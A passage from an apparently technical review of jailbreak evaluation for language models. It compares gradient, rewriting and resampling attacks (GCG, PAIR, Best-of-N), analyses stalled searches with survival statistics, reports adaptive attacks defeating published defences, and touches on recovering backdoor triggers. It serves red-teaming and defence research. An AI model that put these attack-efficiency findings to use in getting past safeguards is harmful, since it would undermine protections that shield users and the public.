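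Comparing GCG with BEAST is a fairer test of the gradient, because BEAST builds a suffix using token probabilities but no gradients and has no template. BEAST averaged 10% in the same experiments, 18 points below GCG. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports a similar pattern on four other targets, with success rates of 8.5% to 37.5% for GCG and 4.6% to 24.6% for BEAST. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so these results only weakly suggest that the gradient helps.

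*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* compares GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N with 512 responses from the target for each behaviour. These are the success rates on 60 *JailbreakBench* behaviours, where the last three targets are models with extra training against attacks:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 83% | 50% |
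| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 68% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 33% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 0% |

No attack won every comparison. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG and PAIR differed by only one successful behaviour, while on Llama-3-8B, Best-of-N's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than GCG's. The order on Llama-3-8B was the same on the other 40 *JailbreakBench* behaviours, with 72% for Best-of-N, 60% for GCG and 40% for PAIR.

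The budgets are equal only in the number of responses counted. The table compares the end of a full GCG search with PAIR's first attempts. GCG ran for 500 steps with 50 responses per step, but the table counts only the last 512 responses and leaves out the computation used to find the suffix. PAIR ran as 512 independent streams of one step each, so its attacker model never received the target's responses and never revised a prompt.

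The same problem affects the paper's estimates of the responses and compute needed to reach an average success rate of 30%. GCG needed 56 responses and PAIR needed 416. The estimated compute is under 100 TFLOPs for GCG and about 92,000 TFLOPs for PAIR, roughly a thousand times as much. But the GCG figure leaves out the 500 steps of optimisation, and the PAIR figure multiplies the compute for every prompt by 75 steps, although PAIR took only one step.

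Correcting both errors reverses the ranking. Without the factor of 75, writing PAIR's 416 prompts takes about 1,200 TFLOPs, and the target's responses add about 1,500 if each takes 3.5 TFLOPs, as before. A full GCG run with 512 candidates per step takes about 360,000 TFLOPs. GCG therefore takes more than a hundred times as much computation as PAIR, though it still needs only about a seventh as many responses from the target once it has its suffix.

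The strongest attack in that paper trains an attacker model on prompts that worked and prompts that didn't, and needs neither gradients through the target nor a separate search for each behaviour. It reached 62% on the model with circuit breakers, where GCG never succeeded. However, the budget of 512 responses doesn't include its training. Each of up to six training rounds used 15,360 prompts spread over 60 behaviours, or 256 per behaviour, so six rounds would add about 1,500 responses for each one. This addition becomes small per behaviour only if a tester reuses the trained model on many new behaviours.

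### Where gradients still win

Gradient attacks can expose weaknesses that prompt rewriting misses. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, this training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Someone who tested only with PAIR would have missed that the model had become easier to attack with strings of odd tokens.

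GCG can also be adapted to pass filters that block unnatural text, with a small drop in success. Boreiko and colleagues built a filter from the frequencies of word pairs in ordinary text, and it blocked standard GCG suffixes. When they restricted GCG to token swaps that passed the filter, its average success rate fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, whose prompts were already fluent, stayed at 13%.

An attacker can sometimes reuse a suffix instead of running a new search. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where each step takes little compute, and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The suffixes worked on 15% of *HarmBench* behaviours but only 6% of those in *JailbreakBench*, and the success rate levelled off early. These rates are low, but reusing suffixes requires no access to the larger model's weights and no optimisation on it.

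*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient attacks "still unreliable" for testing defences and generally recommends methods that work directly on text. That advice suits a tester who can run only one attack. When the weights are available, a tester can also improve the gradient search itself, either by combining many short runs with a better selection rule or by using a method written by an agent. The tester can then sample repeated responses using the attack that the search finds. In the Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, adding a suffix found by GCG changed how quickly success grew with repeated responses from Llama-3.2-3B.

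## How does a stalled search make a model look safer than it is?

A search can fail on a behaviour because no permitted input works or because it missed one that does. Both cases count as zero in the attack success rate. If the judge makes no mistakes, these misses can only lower the rate, and a search that often stalls will miss many working inputs.

### An error in one direction

Let vᵢ be 1 if some permitted input makes the target model fulfil behaviour i, and 0 if no such input exists. Let qᵢ(B) be the probability that the search finds a working input within a budget of B when there is one. With a perfect judge, the search succeeds on behaviour i with probability vᵢqᵢ(B). Over n behaviours,

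E[ASR(B)] = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢqᵢ(B) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ.

The right-hand side is the share of behaviours that are breakable, and the left-hand side falls short of it by the average of vᵢ(1 − qᵢ(B)). The inequality holds for each individual test as well as on average, because a successful search produces an input that works, which proves that vᵢ = 1. A failed search does not prove that vᵢ = 0, since it may have missed an input that works.

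Whether a jailbreak can elicit a behaviour depends on which inputs the test permits. A complete rewrite of the request may elicit a behaviour that no 20-token suffix can.

A larger test set doesn't correct the underestimate from a stalled search. Suppose a model is breakable on 90% of behaviours, and the search finds a working input for half of those. The expected ASR is then 45%. Increasing the test set from 100 behaviours to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 5 points to about 0.5, but the estimate still centres on 45% rather than 90%.

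The error would cancel out of a comparison between two models if the search were equally likely to succeed on both. It often isn't, as in these invented cases:

| | Breakable behaviours | Chance of success per run | ASR, one run | ASR, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.9 | 81% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 0.5 | 45% | 87% |
| Model C | 60% | 0.9 | 54% | 60% |

Models A and B are equally vulnerable, but after one run per behaviour B looks far safer than A. It even looks safer than C, which is breakable on a third fewer behaviours. Five independent runs per behaviour raise B's attack success rate to 0.9 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.87, which nearly closes the gap with A and correctly ranks C as the safest of the three.

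This calculation assumes that each run has the same 0.5 chance of breaking every breakable behaviour in model B. If the search always succeeds on half of them and never on the rest, the attack success rate after five runs is still 45%.

Searches on the same model do differ this much. Xiao and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% with the same number of steps. On Qwen3-4B, *Safe2Harm* (2025) reports rates below 10% for GCG in three comparisons where PAIR reached 35% to 69%, although PAIR can rewrite the request and GCG can't.

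### Failures as censored data

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event being studied has happened, and they have a standard way to handle such data. For example, a medical trial may stop before some patients relapse, so the researchers know only that any relapse comes later. A failed jailbreak search is also censored, because the tester knows only that it had not succeeded when it stopped.

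If F(t) is the probability of success by step t, the survival curve is S(t) = 1 − F(t), the probability that the behaviour is still unbroken. When some searches stop earlier than others, the usual estimate is that of Kaplan and Meier:

Ŝ(t) = Π (1 − d_k/n_k), taken over all steps k up to t,

where n_k is the number of searches still running just before step k and d_k is the number that succeed at it.

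*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to attacks on agents, models that can use software tools. It measures time to first jailbreak in strategies rather than steps. One model writes up to ten attack strategies for a harmful task, and another tries each strategy for up to ten turns of conversation. If all ten strategies fail, the task is censored at ten.

The Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery is the sum of the discovery curve, 1 − Ŝ(s), from the first strategy to the tenth. Suppose an attack breaks 60% of tasks on each of two agents. If every success on the first agent comes at the first strategy, its sum is 10 × 0.6 = 6. If every success on the second comes at the tenth, its sum is 0.6. Both agents have the same ASR, but the attack needed ten strategies to break the second and only one to break the first.

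The curve is reliable up to ten strategies because every unsuccessful attack ran to that limit, but it can't show what an eleventh would have done. Talokar and colleagues also graded how much of each harmful task the agent completed. Raising the limit from five strategies to ten increased the average score by 3 to 5 points on all five agents, so a tester who stopped at five would have missed some of the harm. The confidence intervals around the curves are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 176 prompts were independent, when they are actually four versions each of 44 tasks.

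Censoring causes more trouble when the tester uses a patience rule, which ends a search after a set number of steps without progress. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that standard methods require subjects who drop out to be as likely to have the event later as those who remain. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a typical violation, in which patients who respond badly to a drug are more likely both to change hospitals and disappear from the data, and to give up the drug. A patience rule violates the condition by design because it stops searches for their lack of progress.

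Suppose 100 searches can each run for up to 500 steps. Forty succeed by step 100, and a patience rule then stops another 40 that are no longer improving. Of the 20 that continue, 15 succeed by step 500. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 15/20) = 0.15, which implies a success rate of 85%. This assumes that the stopped searches would have succeeded at the same rate as those that continued, adding 30 successes. If none of them would have succeeded, the correct rate is 55%, the same as the plain ASR, and it is higher if some would have.

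The usual remedy gives extra weight to subjects who stayed in the study but resemble those who left. That can't work with a strict patience rule, because the rule stops every stalled search. A tester could choose ten of the 40 stalled searches at random and let them run to the full 500 steps. If two succeed, each stands for four, so an estimated 8 of the 40 would have succeeded and the overall success rate would be 63%. This is an inference from survival analysis that no jailbreak study seems to have tested.

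### Why success curves flatten

Suppose a search quickly breaks about half of the behaviours and then almost none of the rest. The remaining behaviours may be unbreakable, they may be much harder to break, or their runs may have stalled. These possibilities can look nearly identical for a long time.

In the toy example below, an ordinary behaviour has a 20% chance of success at each step. In the first row, half of the behaviours are ordinary and the rest are unbreakable. In the second, half are ordinary and the rest have a 0.1% chance per step. In the third, all are ordinary, but half of the runs get stuck at the start and never recover.

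| Cause of the flat curve | Success by step 20 | By step 100 | By step 1,000 | Fresh 100-step runs on the behaviours unbroken at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbreakable behaviours | 49% | 50% | 50% | 0 of 50 succeed |
| Easy and hard behaviours | 50% | 55% | 82% | 4 of 45 succeed |
| Stalled runs | 49% | 50% | 50% | 25 of 50 succeed |

At step 100 the rates differ by only five points, which is too small a gap to distinguish them with 100 behaviours. Even at step 1,000, the curve for stalled runs matches the curve for unbreakable behaviours, but starting fresh runs distinguishes the two cases immediately.

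Medical researchers face a similar problem when they estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that a survival curve that levels off above zero can indicate this share if the study follows patients for long enough. *No cure for cure models* questions such estimates because the end of the curve often depends on few patients and no study can observe what happens after it closes. A jailbreak test usually has many unbroken behaviours left at the end, so small numbers are less of a problem, but it also cannot show what would happen with a larger budget.

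There is good evidence that some curves flatten because the test set mixes easy and hard behaviours. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make repeated independent attempts. It lets the chance of success per attempt vary between behaviours according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts (N), the share of unbroken behaviours then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means that many behaviours are very hard. With α = 0.2, if 40% of behaviours remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 25% remain after 1,000 and 16% after 10,000. The success rate keeps rising, but each of these gains takes ten times as many additional attempts as the one before.

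Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per behaviour to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points. It assumes each behaviour's observed success rate is its true rate, so it treats a behaviour with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable. For Best-of-N's random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 81%, but the attack reached 98%.

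These results don't show that every behaviour is breakable. A beta distribution gives every behaviour a nonzero chance of breaking, so the method assumes that all of them will break eventually. A small group of unbreakable behaviours would barely affect predictions at 1,000 attempts. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't account for searches that stall.

To check whether a search has stalled, a tester could randomly split the behaviours it has not yet elicited into two halves, then continue the old runs on one half and start fresh runs on the other, with the same number of extra steps. If the fresh runs succeed more often, the old ones had probably stalled. If both succeed at the same low rate, the behaviours are probably hard to elicit. If the old runs succeed more often, the search was making slow progress and needed more time. These interpretations follow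 from the theory of restarts, but no published jailbreak study seems to have run the experiment.

If neither half succeeds, the tester learns less. When 50 fresh runs all fail, the average chance of success per run is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Ten failed runs on a single behaviour rule out only chances above 26%. Fresh runs can also all share a weakness, as the searches on R2D2 seem to have shared one in their prompt structure. To find out whether a search can succeed at all, the tester needs to run it on a problem known to have a solution.

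### Problems with a known solution

One way to get such problems is to use cases that brute force has already solved, as *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* proposed. Another is to plant a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for image classifiers, where an attack looks for a slight alteration that changes the classifier's answer. Their test works as follows:

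1. Take an image and make many random alterations of it, some well within the permitted size and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last. Train a new last layer to separate the image and its milder alterations from those at the limit.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly. Each alteration at the limit is then a permitted change that flips the answer.
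4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier, and compare it with a similar number of random guesses.

An adequate attack should almost always succeed on this test, so Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. In one case, the attack succeeded on only 4% of images because of an error in the evaluation code. After they fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded on 100%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%. In another case, the original attack ignored the defence's detector for altered images. A new attack that accounted for the detector cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

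A flawed evaluation can pass the test, as two of the 13 did. In one, the attack worked but the evaluation gave it the wrong labels to aim at. In the other, the planted problem was so easy that random guessing solved it more than 75% of the time. A planted problem can also be so hard that even a strong attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defences. A failed test therefore shows that an attack could be improved, but not whether the defence is sound.

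Planting solutions in language models is harder to do well. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 models with backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour when they appear in the input. Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered the triggers. The GCG runs used a five-token suffix and up to 300 steps, and stopped after 40 steps without progress. *ToxScreen* also tested the trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. This shows that the trigger worked, but not that a blind search would have found it, because the trigger was always on the list.

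The gradient searches found other suffixes that jailbroke the models, so they hadn't simply stalled. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical candidate other than the trigger already succeeded on 53% of prompts, so a search could find many working suffixes and nothing steered it toward the planted one. A known-solution test for jailbreaks should therefore count any working input as a success and use problems where few other inputs work. It should also avoid triggers that have no effect until every token is correct, because the loss then gives no guidance and any search is reduced to guessing.

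A tester can avoid planting anything by using behaviours that another search has already broken. Suppose one suffix search breaks 40 of 100 behaviours, a different one breaks 60, and 30 are on both lists. At least 70 behaviours are then breakable. The first search broke half of the behaviours that the second broke. If it breaks half of all breakable behaviours, there are 40/0.5 = 80 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping in the same way. This estimate is too low if the same behaviours are easy for both searches, which seems likely. Like the split between old and fresh runs, this is a proposal rather than an established method for jailbreaks.

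### Defences that looked strong until the attack improved

Image classifiers provide the clearest precedent for mistaking a stuck search for a robust model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived attackers of a useful gradient. For example, a defence might process the image with a step that has no usable gradient, or add randomness that changes the gradient each time it is computed. Alterations that would fool the classifier still existed, but the standard attack couldn't follow the gradient to find them.

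Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to these obstacles and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Under attack, five of the seven classifiers had an accuracy of 5% or less, one had 9% and one had 55%. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. They kept accuracies of 47% and 15%, and the attacks did not invalidate the original claims for the defence that kept 47%. An attack can therefore fail because a defence is robust, but the failure rate alone doesn't show which defences are.

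Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack has got stuck:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- The attack fails even when it may alter the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds solutions that the gradient attack misses.
- Permitting larger alterations doesn't raise the success rate.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences with obfuscated gradients show none of the signs on the checklist, so passing it is only weak evidence that a defence's gradients are not obfuscated. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automate part of the diagnosis of failed attacks with six measures taken from the optimisation, each linked to a fix.

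Not every sign of a stalled search applies to jailbreaks. In the image tests, black-box and white-box attacks search the same set of alterations, so a white-box attack should never do worse. PAIR and GCG search different sets of inputs, which could explain PAIR's lead on some models. A stalled GCG search is more likely if random token changes succeed where GCG fails with the same suffix length, or if a longer suffix doesn't help.

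In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* brought the same challenge to language models. Its team, which included Carlini, retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They had four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggests the mutations, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it and gave it ample computing power. They followed the original evaluations where possible and checked the successes by hand. The automated attacks reached these rates:

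| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | above 80% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as without a defence.)

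Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attack prompts from a public test set had succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

These gaps reflect more than stalling. Many of the earlier evaluations used a fixed list of prompts, with no search that could have stalled, and the retest changed the design of the attacks and the resources behind them. Against MELON, the genetic search reached 76% without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full details, which gives some idea of how much design matters. The team also chose which defences to test, so the table doesn't show how often published defences fail overall.

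Even the new rates are lower bounds. The team compared the genetic search directly with human participants on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the humans, taken together, succeeded on 100%. If the team had relied on the search alone, it would have counted almost a third of these scenarios as safe. The humans had an advantage because there were many of them and only one had to succeed.

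### Is a hard search a form of protection?

A low attack success rate can reflect real protection even when harmful inputs exist, as long as nobody can find them. Cryptography depends on a similar idea, since a secret key always exists but would take too long to find. *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts this principle but points out that breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can supply, whereas a few days on ordinary graphics processors may be enough to defeat a language model's defences.

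The first person to run the search also does most of the computing. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that using a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero computing operations by their measure. If a search takes 100 hours on one processor and 1,000 people use the result, the average is six minutes of processor time per person. The amount of computing needed can also drop without any change to the model, as it did when Xiao and colleagues got more from the same 500 steps.

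The difficulty of finding a jailbreak gives more protection when attackers can reach a model only through a company's interface. The company can limit calls, suspend accounts and block a suffix once it starts to circulate. How much this helps depends on how many calls an attacker needs. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, random text changes elicited 95% of the tested behaviours from Llama-3.1-8B within 484 attempts each, so only a strict limit would have stopped them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't impose any limit, and attackers can keep searching on copies that no later fix will reach.

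## What does success within many attempts tell us?

An attack success rate is usually the share of behaviours with at least one successful attempt, but testers can combine attempts in other ways, and these measure different things. Suppose a tester tries three prompt templates once each on four behaviours:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour 1** | success | failure | failure |
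| **Behaviour 2** | success | success | success |
| **Behaviour 3** | failure | failure | success |
| **Behaviour 4** | failure | failure | failure |

Five of the 12 attempts succeed (42%). At least one template works on three of the four behaviours (75%), the best single template works on two (50%), and all three templates work on one (25%). Published studies don't label these rates consistently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper first presented at NeurIPS in 2025, found that "Top-1" meant at least one success in one study and the best single template in another.

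Under the usual rule, the rate can only rise as attempts are added. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (*The Great Pretender*, 2026) use the opposite rule and count a prompt only if a judge rules against the model in every one of k checks. Going from one check to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 points. The drop vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from inconsistent judging and doesn't show that the prompts were unreliable. They used only ten test prompts.

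### How a 1% chance becomes 98%

For independent attempts, the arithmetic is the same as for cold restarts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392, even though the attack is no better on the last attempt than on the first.

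The figure 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The generation exploitation attack leaves the request unaltered and varies the settings that control how the software picks tokens. Its creators sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to choose the best one to send to the judge. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But they used only one response per behaviour for GCG, generated from the suffix it had reached after 500 steps.

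Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. A closer comparison would take 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search, sample one response to each, and count the attack as a success if any response was a jailbreak. They proposed this test but didn't run it, so we don't know which attack is stronger at 392 responses.

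They reran generation exploitation with 49 responses at each setting. On the 13B model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. The chance of at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The settings therefore helped mainly because the attack had many attempts. If GCG's 31% came from similar requests, one GCG response was more likely to succeed than one response to a plain request.

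### Resampling as a baseline

The simplest attack is to send the same request again. Chouldechova and colleagues tried it on 160 requests from a large study of 17 jailbreaks. That study had given each jailbreak about 50 attempts but compared it against a baseline of one response to the unaltered request. On Llama-2-7B, the baseline success rate was 31%. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, it rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

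These figures don't prove that the jailbreaks add little, because the two studies used different judges and a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal. Many of the 160 requests also weren't really harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break the relevant policy for only one of the ten requests about political activity.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the idea under more ordinary conditions. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a common program for running open models. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% by an informal manual check. Under the judge that gave 50%, none of the eight jailbreaks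 in the same study exceeded 30% on this model. But the jailbreaks had at most 25 responses per request, so this comparison is as uneven as the one between generation exploitation and GCG.

### What makes two rates comparable

The estimand of a measured rate is the quantity it is meant to estimate. For GCG in the published comparison, the estimand is the probability that one response to the final suffix succeeds on a randomly chosen behaviour. For generation exploitation, it is the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds. Testing more behaviours would make both estimates more precise, but they would still estimate different quantities.

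Chouldechova and colleagues define an estimand by what counts as success, which population of requests the test set represents, what the attacker may do, and how the tester combines attempts. They give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the two estimands would support the claim being made. The second, measurement validity, is that the measured rates accurately estimate them.

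Comparisons between categories of harm often fail the first condition. If a test set has mild requests about adult content and extreme ones about hate speech, a higher success rate for adult content may reflect only the choice of requests. The comparison would make sense if both groups of requests were samples of what people actually ask the model. The harmless requests among the 160 violate the second condition, and so does a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on another.

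Before the experiment, testers should define precisely what they want to estimate. They should then check that complying with each request would really be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target model and attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also say that a new attack given K attempts should outperform K responses to the unaltered request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the same generation settings for both and reporting the success rate of a single response to the unaltered request, which separates the benefit of the new prompt from the benefit of extra attempts.

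### Why the average chance is not enough

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of single attempts. If it always works on one request in five and never on the rest, then after 49 attempts at each request it has still succeeded on only 20% of them. If every attempt at every request has a 20% chance, it has succeeded at least once on almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this difference when they raised the temperature on the 13B model. The chance of success fell for many requests and rose slightly from almost zero for others. The average barely changed, but more requests succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

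For independent attempts, the success rate within K attempts is

ASR@K = 1 − E[(1 − p)^K],

where E is the average over behaviours. Putting the average p into the single-behaviour formula gives a figure that is too high whenever p varies and K is more than one, because extra attempts are wasted on behaviours that are already easy. Nguyen and colleagues' results contain an example. A fixed science-fiction template succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna-7B with one response and 66% with five. If every request had had a 32% chance, five responses would have given 85%.

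The beta-distribution method of Feng and colleagues, described earlier, dates from January 2026 and is called SABER. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). The share of behaviours still unbroken after K attempts is then

1 − ASR@K = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + K) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + K)],

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The formula implies that after j failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + j). This falls with each failure, because the behaviours that remain are increasingly the hard ones.

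Two models can have the same 10% success rate for single attempts but differ in how that success is spread across behaviours. For model A, with α = 1 and β = 9, most behaviours have a modest chance of success, and the median is about 7%. For model B, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, half of the behaviours have a chance of roughly 0.1% or less, while about 8% have a better than even chance.

| Attempts per behaviour | Model A | Model B | Every behaviour at 10% |
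|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 92% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% | over 99.9% |

A tester who made one attempt per behaviour would find the two models equally safe, but with 100 attempts per behaviour, model A would look more than twice as vulnerable as the other.

To predict the rate at a large K from n attempts per behaviour, SABER estimates α from the number of successes on each behaviour and then uses

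ASR@K ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/K)^α.

For model B, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 gives 1 − 0.59 × 0.1^0.1, or 53%, which matches the table. (Feng and colleagues remark that a small α makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.) Solving for K shows that reaching 90% takes 81 attempts per behaviour on model A and about five billion on model B.

In tests, SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 2.3 points when based on 50 attempts per behaviour, and by 1.3 points when based on 200. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge.

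Feng and colleagues also found a case where the better attack depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes was ahead of random text changes at one attempt but behind at 15. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes led by 93% to 75%. The order switches because, in the fitted distributions, the suffix-writing model has a higher average chance of success (about 27%, compared with 15%) but a lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37), so there are many more behaviours on which it almost never works.

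This reversal is between two attacks on one model. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that rankings of models can also change between single responses and repeated sampling.

### The hardest behaviour in the test set

A prediction of five billion attempts relies on the beta distribution being right about behaviours that almost never break, where there is little data. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, published in September, disputes that part of it. Biroli's model comes from the physics of glasses, in which particles stay trapped until random motion carries them over an energy barrier. For one altered version of a request, the chance that a response is harmful is

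p = exp(−a − h/T),

capped at 1. Here a is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is an extra barrier that differs at random between altered versions, and T is the temperature. With a = 3, h = 2 and T = 1, p is 0.7%. A luckier alteration with h = 0 raises it to 5%. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests, and together they give the success rate for any number of altered versions and any number of responses to each.

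With one response per version, the two models differ mainly in how many extremely hard behaviours they imply. Biroli's model implies fewer, so as K grows, the share of unbroken behaviours falls increasingly faster than the fixed power of K that SABER predicts. If Biroli's model is right, SABER should underestimate success at large budgets. Feng and colleagues did notice that their errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

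Biroli tested the trap and beta models on 400 requests to two small Qwen models, fitting them to 100 altered versions of each request and predicting the result for 10,000. The trap model's estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the beta model's by a factor of 1.7 on one target and nearly 2 on the other. However, fitting the trap model took 300 responses to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, which is three times as many as the experiment it was predicting. The result is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the trap model can forecast the outcome with fewer responses than the experiment itself. Most of the experiments altered requests by adding noise to their embeddings, which requires white-box access. A smaller check used ordinary text changes.

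Biroli's second point applies whichever distribution is right. In a test set of P behaviours, the expected share still unbroken after K attempts is

(1/P) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^K.

As K grows, the easier behaviours almost always break, so differences in the success rate depend mainly on the hardest one. Suppose a set has three behaviours with chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% per attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the first two have almost certainly broken, and the expected success rate is 88%. If the tester had chosen a behaviour with a 0.01% chance instead of the one with 0.1%, that single choice would have lowered the expected rate by 18 points, to 70%.

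Biroli found that the measured curve followed the fitted law until the hardest request accounted for most of the unbroken share, which then fell exponentially. This change came sooner in smaller random subsets of the requests, and a larger set delays it but does not prevent it. The Kempner Institute's work on jailbreak scaling had reported a similar change from slow to exponential growth, and Biroli argues that a limited test set could produce it without any change in how the model behaves. A suffix that makes every behaviour easier would also make the change come sooner.

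### When are many attempts a fair test?

Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works makes sense when the attacker can keep trying and needs only one good response, as when someone runs a model with published weights on their own computer. The attacker must also be able to recognise the good response among hundreds of bad ones. In the generation-exploitation experiments, the success rate fell only modestly when a separate scoring model chose the response instead of the judge. But the scoring model had the same kind of training as the judge, and a person who doesn't know the subject may find it harder to tell correct instructions from plausible nonsense.

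Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, defend the rule as a measure of what a model can produce. They also suggest that about three responses reveal most of the harmful behaviour a tester could observe in practice. However, they never sampled more than five, and they used small models and simple heuristic judges. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate of random text changes kept rising well beyond five attempts, from 76% at 200 attempts to 89% at 1,000 under one judge.

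Developers have a different reason to care about rare failures. Beyer and colleagues point out that real-world risk comes from large numbers of people sampling responses. If one response in a million is harmful, there is a 63% chance that a million responses will include at least one harmful response.

The average chance of success can be enough to estimate this kind of risk. Suppose 100 people each make one attempt at a behaviour chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.9%, for both model A and model B. The two models differ only when someone keeps trying the same behaviour. A developer therefore needs one estimand to know whether anyone will get a harmful response and another to know whether a determined attacker will get a particular response.

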